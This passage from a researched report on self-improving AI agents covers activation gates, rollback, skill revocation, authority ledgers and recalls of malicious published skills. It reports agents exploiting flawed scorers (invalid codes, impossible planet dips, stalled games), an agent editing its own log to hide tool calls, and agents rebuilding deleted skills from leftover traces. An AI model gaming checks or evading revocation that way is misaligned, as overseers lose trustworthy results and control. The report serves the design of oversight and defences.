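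The definition of tampering ignores intent and includes faults such as incomplete records, so these figures are not rates of deliberate cheating. The auditor also makes mistakes. When Wang and colleagues planted edits in real changes, the auditor found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a round contained ten harmless edits and the false alarms were independent, the auditor would flag the round almost half the time.

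### A higher score and fewer wins

A test can mislead even if nobody tampers with it. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the Darwin Gödel Machine's method to Gomoku, a board game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. An agent repeatedly rewrote a program that played the game, using a computed score to decide which versions to keep. The researchers then tested each version in 20 games against the strongest of three computer opponents and on 1,756 fixed positions for which the rules determine the good moves.

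| Version | Score | Won | Undecided | Lost | Positions handled well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | not given | 20 | 0 | 0 | 48.7% |
| 1 | 150.4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 78.6% |
| 2 | 275.2 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 70.7% |
| 3 | 347.0 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 70.5% |
| 5 | 357.8 | 9 | 11 | 0 | 64.6% |
| 6 | 312.6 | 0 | 11 | 9 | 63.0% |
| 7 | 312.6 | 0 | 11 | 9 | 63.0% |

(Version 4 was a side branch.) Between versions 3 and 5, the score rose while wins fell from 19 to 9. The score included the terms

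150*w* + *L*,

where *w* is the share of games won against the strongest opponent and *L* is the average number of moves in those games. A program that won every game in 30 moves would earn 180 points from these terms. One that stalled every game for 200 moves would earn 200 points without winning any. Version 5 never lost, but 11 of its games were still undecided at the 200-move limit.

Version 6 won no games and lowered the score by 45 points, but the agent kept it. A gate that rejected any drop in the score would have stopped version 6 but admitted version 5. Version 5 mishandled 103 positions that version 3 had handled well, and it gained none in return. To stop it, the gate would also have had to check for lost abilities. Version 7 was almost the same as version 6 in play, choosing a different move in only one of 7,234 positions.

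However, testing on fixed positions can't replace playing whole games. Version 1 did best on the positions but lost every game. No later version matched the starting program's 20 wins, which is a good reason to compare each candidate with the original as well as with its predecessor. Although this was one lineage in one game, and the agent was rewriting a player rather than itself, it shows how an agent can follow a badly designed score without altering the test.

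### The Infinity Machine's gate

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent designed around these problems. Ganesan ran it in October 2026 on problems whose answers a program can check, and it improved on four published results in quantum information.

The system has two parts, a kernel that no agent can write to and a genome that holds everything the system may change about itself. The kernel contains the scorers, hidden data, spending limits and gate. The genome includes the system's prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons and the instructions for the agent that proposes changes. The kernel records tool calls itself, so an agent cannot hide them by editing its own log, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

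A proposed change to the genome goes through four steps:

1. The kernel rejects the change if it touches more than 12 files or alters any kernel file.
2. The old and new versions attempt three familiar tasks and two held-out tasks, which the kernel scores from 0 to 1.
3. The kernel rejects the change if either group's score falls by more than 0.03, or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run.
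4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change for a person to review instead of activating it.

The margin of 0.03 allows for noise, but each task runs only once, so the noise could easily be larger. Small losses can also add up. Ten successive changes could each lose 0.03 on the held-out tasks while gaining on the familiar ones, for a total loss of 0.3. Comparing every candidate with a fixed early version would reveal the cumulative loss.

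The gate has evaluated only one change that the system wrote for itself, a set of four lessons for the playbook. One lesson was not to repeat searches covered in earlier notes, and another was to run a one-minute trial before spending heavily on a method. With these lessons, the agent ran more experiments. Its score on the familiar tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and its held-out score stayed at 1.000. But the cost rose by a factor of 2.02, from $2.72 to $5.50, so the gate rejected the change.

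The rejection followed the rules, and the gain was small enough to be noise. But it is weak evidence of whether the gate would accept a good change, because no change could have improved on the old version's perfect held-out score. All the research results came from the original genome. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

### Four gamed scorers

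The system's agents found many more exploits in the scorers for its research problems. These scorers judged solutions, not changes to the genome, but agents could exploit a gate in the same way.

| Task | Flaw in the scorer | What the agent submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Build the smallest neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers | It did not count constants written into the program | A "one-parameter" network with four of its five weights rewritten as constants |
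| Find a larger error-correcting code for seven quantum bits | It gave partial credit for near misses | An invalid code that scored 0.8127, when the best valid one scored 0.80 |
| Find planets that dim a star as they pass in front of it | It set no physical limits | Dips in brightness of 500% to 1,200%, although a star can lose at most 100% |
| The same search with a revised scorer | It capped the credit for some kinds of discovery but not others | 240 single dips and 39 pairs of dips, from the uncapped kinds |

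Agents usually found the exploit within one round of attempts. Across the first fourteen problems, 39 of 104 recorded runs scored higher than their starting solution. In eight of those 39, some or all of the gain came from a flaw in the scorer that Ganesan later fixed.

None of the agents could edit these scorers. The planet search also hid part of the data, but the hidden score had the same flaws as the public one. When Ganesan re-scored one set of claims under stricter rules, its public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and its hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75. Hidden data can expose a solution that fits only the data the agent has seen, but cannot reliably expose an exploit of a rule that both scores share.

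In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit themselves, one in its notebook and the other when asked what a reviewer might object to. Ganesan calls reading the notebooks "a cheap detector". It works only while agents keep writing their exploits down, and a gate that rejected every change whose notes disclosed an exploit might favour agents that leave it out of their notes.

Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a sandbox. But unlike the STOP researchers, Ganesan did not search the logs systematically, so the true rate of such attempts is unknown.

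### A score that pointed the wrong way

The Infinity Machine can also run without a person after launch. An agent then chooses the problem and writes the scorer, and three checks replace a person's approval. The kernel runs the scorer on solutions whose results are already known. A second agent tries to make the scorer accept invalid solutions and checks that the published record is current. After the search, another agent that has never seen the scorer writes its own program to check the best result.

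In the first such run, the task gave the largest known code of a certain type as 215 words, but the second agent found that someone had already published one with 223. Without this check, the system could have downloaded the larger code and claimed a new record.

The next run concerned sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. For lists of 31 items, the best known network used 180 comparisons, and the aim was to find a shorter one. The agent wanted 186 comparisons to score 0 and 175 to score 1, but it entered the two ends of the range in the wrong order. For a network with *x* comparisons, the intended and actual scores were

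(186 − *x*)/11 and (*x* − 175)/11.

A record-breaking network with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364, below the existing record's 0.455. The scorer passed all eight known cases and rejected all 23 attempts to fool it, and the independent program agreed with it about the best network. These checks showed that the scorer recognized valid networks and counted comparisons correctly, but none of them tested whether a better network got a higher score.

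The search found no network with 179 comparisons, so the error did not affect the result. If it had found one, the final report would have left it out, because the system reports the solution with the highest score. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task and noticed it before any agent started work, so a test can be wrong whoever writes it. Scoring two known solutions and confirming that the better one wins can catch this kind of mistake. For the repair agent's gate, an engineer could submit one helper that backs up the database and one that does not.

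### Holding back large gains

The Infinity Machine holds gains above 0.3 for review, which makes sense because exploits often produce a sudden jump. The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating agent reached a perfect score after two changes, and the adding network seemed to shrink from five parameters to one in a few minutes.

Suppose that one change in 50 exploits the test, that half of these exploits gain more than 0.3, and that only one honest change in 1,000 does. An engineer who reviewed every change that gained more than 0.3 would see about one change in 90, and 91% of those would be exploits. That would be a good use of the engineer's time, but the other half of the exploits would pass without review.

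An exploit may raise the score only slightly. The invalid quantum code beat the valid one by only 0.0127, and the Gomoku program's score rose by about 3% as its wins fell by half. A reversed score produces no suspicious gain, because it makes real improvements look like losses. An agent could also build up a large false gain through several changes, each below the threshold.

The rule could never have taken effect on the five tasks the Infinity Machine's gate used, because the old version already scored 0.927 and 1.000 out of a possible 1, so the largest possible gain was 0.073. A company should choose tasks that leave room for improvement and set the threshold by the size of gains it has already checked. For example, AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites raised its score by 0.075 in total, so a threshold of 0.3 would have been far too high there. An engineer could also review a random sample of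 the smaller gains to estimate roughly how many exploits get through.

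## Revocation and rollback

Some harmful changes will get through any activation gate, so a company also needs ways to undo them. It can disable a skill, withdraw authority, restore an earlier version of the agent or its library, or reverse an effect in the outside world, and each of these can succeed while the others fail.

Suppose the company discovers that the repair agent's deployment helper skips the database backup. Three child agents are using the helper, and one deployment has already destroyed a day's bookings. The table shows what each response would achieve on its own.

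| Response | What it achieves | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the helper from the library | New sessions cannot load it | The three child agents have their own copies, and the live server still accepts their password |
| Cancel the live server's password | No agent can deploy, with or without the helper | The helper will skip the backup again as soon as an agent gets a new password |
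| Restore last week's library | This week's additions disappear, including the release script | The helper was already in last week's library |
| Rebuild the bookings from payment records | Customers get their bookings back | The agent can destroy them again tomorrow |

Cancelling the password is usually the best first step because it works against every copy of the helper, including copies nobody knows about. But it also stops harmless deployments and may leave the server half updated if one is in progress.

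An agent's effects outside its own files are the hardest to reverse. L3M's harness can undo an agent's edits to its own files, but not code that the agent has sent to a repository. Nobody can unsend an email, and if an agent has paid unnecessary refunds, the company can only ask for the money back.

### Deleted skills and their descendants

Deleting a faulty skill may not help much if the agent has already written other skills with its help. Shang and colleagues tested this on the library that their agent built without a gate. By round five, the agent's success rate on the 50 tasks had fallen 12.3 points from its peak in round three. Deleting the eight skills that the researchers had identified as the sources of harm left 171 skills and recovered 1.7 points. Deleting the descendants of those eight skills as well brought the recovery to 6.7 points, still 5.6 points short of the peak.

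One of the harmful skills dealt with conflicts between two versions of the same code. The agent wrote it in round three and derived two more skills from it in round four. Both remained after the original skill was deleted, and the agent still failed four of the seven related tasks in the final test.

Shang and colleagues conclude that the damage is "structurally irreversible". If *M* is the library, *s* a faulty skill, *D*(*s*) its descendants and *R* the success rate, they argue that

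*R*(*M* without *s*) < *R*(*M* without *s* and *D*(*s*))

whenever at least one descendant has inherited the fault. That condition is too weak. A faulty skill might have ten descendants, of which one is faulty and nine are useful, and deleting all ten could then lower the success rate. The inequality holds only if the descendants do more harm than good overall.

The measurements are also too noisy to support precise conclusions. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two points, so deleting the source skills recovered the equivalent of less than one task. The agent attempted each task three times, and attempts at the same task are not independent. Even if all 150 attempts were independent, a difference of 6.7 points would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

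A simpler objection to the claim of irreversibility is that the researchers could have restored an earlier skill library if they had saved it. The skills are text files, and the model's weights never changed, so with the 105 skills from round three back in place, the agent should again have solved about 62% of the tasks. Restoring that library would have removed the 74 skills added in rounds four and five, but this would have been a small loss because, in this run, those skills did more harm than good as a group. But a company that discovered a fault after a year and rolled back the same way would lose a year of useful skills along with the bad ones.

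A saved library also keeps any faults it had when it was saved. The harmful skill for code conflicts dates from round three, so the saved copy could well contain it, and the agent might derive the same two bad skills from it again. The company would have to restore the library and delete that skill before letting the agent continue.

The experiment therefore suggests that deleting skills one by one is a poor repair, but it does not rule out others. To make better repairs possible, a company can save a copy of the library before each new batch of skills, store it where the agent cannot change it, and record which earlier skills were used to make each new one.

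Such records need a definition of descent. Shang and colleagues count a skill as a descendant if the agent had the earlier skill in its context when writing the new one. If the harness always loads the whole library, every later skill descends from every earlier one, and deleting a skill and its descendants amounts to restoring the library from before that skill was added. The harness could instead record only the skills that the new one calls or copies from. Revocation would then delete fewer useful skills, but it could miss a skill based on a bad idea that the agent had read in an earlier one.

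### Rebuilding a deleted skill

An agent may also rebuild a deleted skill from traces left elsewhere. Suppose the company deletes the deployment helper and everything derived from it. A month later, the repair agent finds the dozen commands, in order, in an old transcript and writes the same helper again, still without the backup.

*OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents 88 test cases in which an agent can recover a removed skill, or its effect, from leftover material such as a transcript, a memory entry or a description of a tool's inputs. Without any defence, all 88 attempts succeeded, so removing a skill from the official list is not enough to disable it. The tests don't measure how often an agent would rebuild a skill by itself, because the researchers supplied both the leftovers and a route back to the skill.

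One defence first removes traces of a revoked skill from several places, including the skill list, memory, files and transcripts. It then marks any remaining material that comes from the skill and follows the mark through the agent's later steps. The agent may read and summarize marked material, but the defence checks the material before the agent saves it as a tool or runs it. With this defence, 10 of the 88 attempts succeeded, and all 64 ordinary tasks still worked. An earlier version with simpler rules let 66 attempts succeed.

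The improvement may be smaller in a real system. Across all 160 benchmark cases, the defence blocked an action in about 8% and only recorded a warning in another 46%. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that these warnings are not evidence of enforcement in production.

Deleting transcripts would also make it harder for the company to find out what went wrong. The company could instead move them to storage that engineers can read but agents cannot.

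### Authority after replacement and copying

Withdrawing authority gets harder when an agent can replace or copy itself. Zhu and Wang give the example of two successors that each inherit a 100-unit budget. Their code changes are harmless and each stays within the original's limits, but together they can spend 200 units and run in two places at once, where the original could run in only one. They could also combine permissions that are safe only when held separately.

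Zhu and Wang use a ledger that no agent can edit. For every generation, it records a fingerprint of the code and settings, the parent, the full list of ancestors, the remaining allowance and a serial number that is never reused. A program called the broker checks the ledger before each protected action. The ledger handles each way of changing the agent differently.

When a new version replaces an old one, authority passes from the old version to the new one in a single indivisible step. If revoking and granting authority were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both versions able to spend, or neither. While a replacement is pending, the ledger also rejects new spending by the old version, which could otherwise use up the allowance before the transfer.

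When one version of an agent forks into several, the original stops and its successors share its unspent budget. If the original has spent 25 of its 100 units, the successors' shares can add up to at most 75. In the prototype, only one successor can receive permission for each kind of action, so two successors could not both deploy to the live server. This rule is simple, but it would hinder a company that wants several copies of an agent to do the same job.

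Rolling back to old code creates a new generation with a new serial number, which needs its own approval. It receives only authority that is still available. Suppose the repair agent has spent 90 of the 100 units in its budget when the company restores January's version. In January the agent had all 100, but the restored version gets at most 10. Otherwise an agent could refill its budget by asking for a rollback.

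One inequality covers all three cases. Let *B* be the original grant, *s* everything that any generation has spent under it, and *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on the amounts that the active generations have left. The ledger maintains

*s* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *B*.

Replacing, copying or restoring an agent never reduces *s*, so none of these can create new spending power.

### Cutting off a lineage

To revoke a version and everything that descends from it, the company makes a lineage cut. Let *A*(*g*) be the set containing generation *g* and all its ancestors, and *C* the set of generations that the company has cut. The broker approves an action by *g* only if

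*A*(*g*) ∩ *C* = ∅,

which means that *g* has no cut ancestor and is not cut itself.

Suppose version 2 of the repair agent introduced a harmful rule, and a copy of version 4 is running on a laptop that the company can't reach. The company adds version 2 to *C*. The copy's ancestry is {1, 2, 3, 4}, so the broker will refuse its next protected action. Until then the copy can keep running, and it can do any damage that doesn't require the broker's approval, such as deleting files on the laptop.

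Revoking a version and its descendants requires both a record of which version produced which and a permission check before each action. Without the record, the broker would block version 2 but could not identify version 4 as its descendant. If permissions were checked only at startup, a copy that was already running could keep using its permission after revocation. Sending a stop message to every descendant would not solve this, since some may be offline and others may start later.

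Replacing a version normally does not cut it. Version 1 loses its authority when version 2 takes over, but version 2 remains valid.

If the company decides after a cut that one of the descendants is safe, it has to issue a new grant, based on evidence from someone the agent does not control. The new generation starts a fresh lineage, and its authority must still fit under a permanent ceiling for the whole group of agents. Zhu and Wang allow re-authorization only when no version in the group is active, so the company might have to stop healthy versions first.

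The company may need a new grant even to go back to a version it trusts. Under the protocol, a restored version counts as a successor of the version it replaces. If the company cuts version 2 and then tries to replace version 4 with version 1's code, the restored copy still descends from version 2, so the broker refuses it. The broker also refuses the copy if the company restores it first and cuts version 2 afterwards. An ordinary rollback is therefore enough only when the company does not also need to cut the faulty version.

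A lineage cut revokes only authority. The harmful rule stays in the agent's files and could return to use if a reviewer misses it when approving a new grant. A payment that the broker approved before the cut still goes through.

### What the theorems and tests show

Zhu and Wang prove that, under their protocol, the active generations together never exceed the original grant or the permanent ceiling. They also prove that no descendant of a cut version can get a new action approved, that a predecessor and its successor never hold the same authority at once, and that a rollback does not bring old authority back. The proofs use ten assumptions, which amount to the following:

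- Every protected action passes through the broker, which checks the current ledger and all cuts each time.
- Every generation has exactly one recorded parent, except those that start a new lineage. Nobody can forge a record, and the ledger never loses or reverses one.
- Each change to the ledger happens completely or not at all, and each transfer names the exact versions and amounts. If an agent repeats a request after a lost connection, the broker returns the first answer without acting or charging twice.
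- The description of an action keeps every detail that the company's rules depend on.
- The evidence for approving a new generation comes from someone it does not control.

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 decisions for which they had fixed the right answers in advance. Twenty-four of the decisions pair each of six parts of an agent that might change, such as its code, model or memory rules, with each of four kinds of change: a harmless rewrite, a reduction in authority, an attempt to gain authority, and a weakening of the controls. The other eight include legitimate replacements and attacks such as copying a budget to two successors. The prototype decided all 32 correctly. The researchers also compared it with simplified versions of four other rules.

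| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Permission lasts as long as the session | 14 |
| Any change cancels the permission | 18 |
| Revocation follows recorded delegations | 23 |
| Each successor must fit under a fixed ceiling | 29 |
| The full protocol | 32 |

Refusing the change was the right answer in 18 cases, so a rule that refuses every change scores 18. The fixed ceiling made only three mistakes, all involving copied budgets or inherited lineage. The full protocol therefore matters most to companies that run several versions of an agent at once or need to revoke old ones.

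The researchers also tested whether a crash could leave two versions active. They killed the program at 16 points during a replacement, and each time it recovered with exactly one active version.

The researchers also tried the prototype with the published code of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They used that system's editing tool to make one change they had written themselves, then started the changed copy as a new process. The prototype gave the copy its authority and then refused an action by the old version. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement loop did not run, so no agent chose or wrote the change. The researchers then repeated the 32 decisions with this copy and with a descendant produced by another system, OurArk. All 64 results were correct, but they come from the same 32 cases and only two modified agents.

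The 32 decisions show that the prototype follows its rules in situations its designers thought of, but they do not give an error rate for real use. Even if they were a random sample of real decisions, 32 correct answers would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 9%. Each case also states in advance how a change will affect the agent's authority. In practice, somebody has to work that out from the code, which is likely to be the harder task. The prototype does not verify who sends it commands, which a real system would have to do.

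### Recalls of published skills

A company can keep a ledger of its own agents, but a published skill may have copies on thousands of machines that its publisher does not control. Skill hubs, the websites where people share skills, can flag a suspicious skill or make it less visible, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). Those measures warn new users but do not by themselves change copies already installed.

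In February 2026, ClawHub, a hub for OpenClaw skills, removed a malicious skill that posed as the hub's own management tool. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a variant with a slightly different name was still available and had nearly 100 installations. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, ClawHub has since removed the skills used in several early attacks or marked them as malicious.

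Removing the original publisher may achieve just as little. Since July 2026, an attacker has published fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills that install malware on Windows computers. The first account no longer exists, but the company AIR Security still counted 487 public code repositories with the malware on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these, 413 were copies of other repositories. One of the skills was still on the hub skills.sh, with three security audits marked as passed.

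These accounts describe removals from hubs and deleted accounts, but no recall that reached installed copies. A better-documented withdrawal involved an editor extension rather than a skill. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. Cursor removed it, temporarily closed the whole marketplace and said no more than 5,000 users were affected. But according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), updating to the next version did not remove the settings the malicious code had installed. The attacker's login key could also remain on the machine.

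Claude Code has a mechanism that could recall skills distributed in plugins, which are packages of add-ons. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains that a publisher can remove a plugin from its list and add an entry recording that the plugin no longer exists. When a user next starts Claude Code with that plugin in the settings, Claude Code removes it from the settings and displays a notice.

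The entry helps only once it reaches the user's machine. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not automatically update plugins from third-party marketplaces by default, and a running session keeps the versions it has loaded. A user who never refreshes the list may keep a dangerous plugin for months. Claude Code also cannot rewrite settings that a company's administrators control, so the administrators have to remove the plugin from those settings.

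A recall that deletes every installed copy of a skill may still leave its effects behind. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a real skill called project-init that made every later agent session download and run an attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. A skill can also add lines to the instruction files that an agent reads at startup. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the agent cannot tell these lines from the user's own and that they usually remain after the user removes the skill.

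A cleanup can look complete but leave damage behind. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent's system acquired an unwanted software package. Eighteen hours later, an oversight agent had removed the package and added a rule against such changes, which the first agent acknowledged. But 107 folders of unwanted skills remained, and a damaged index left out 17 of the original skills. A full review fixed both problems three days after the incident. A saved list of the expected skills would have made the problems much easier to spot.

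AIR Security advises anyone who installed one of the fake coding skills to wipe the affected computer, reinstall its software, and use a different machine to change every password the affected computer held. This removes the malware and makes the stolen passwords useless, but it cannot take back data the attacker has already copied.
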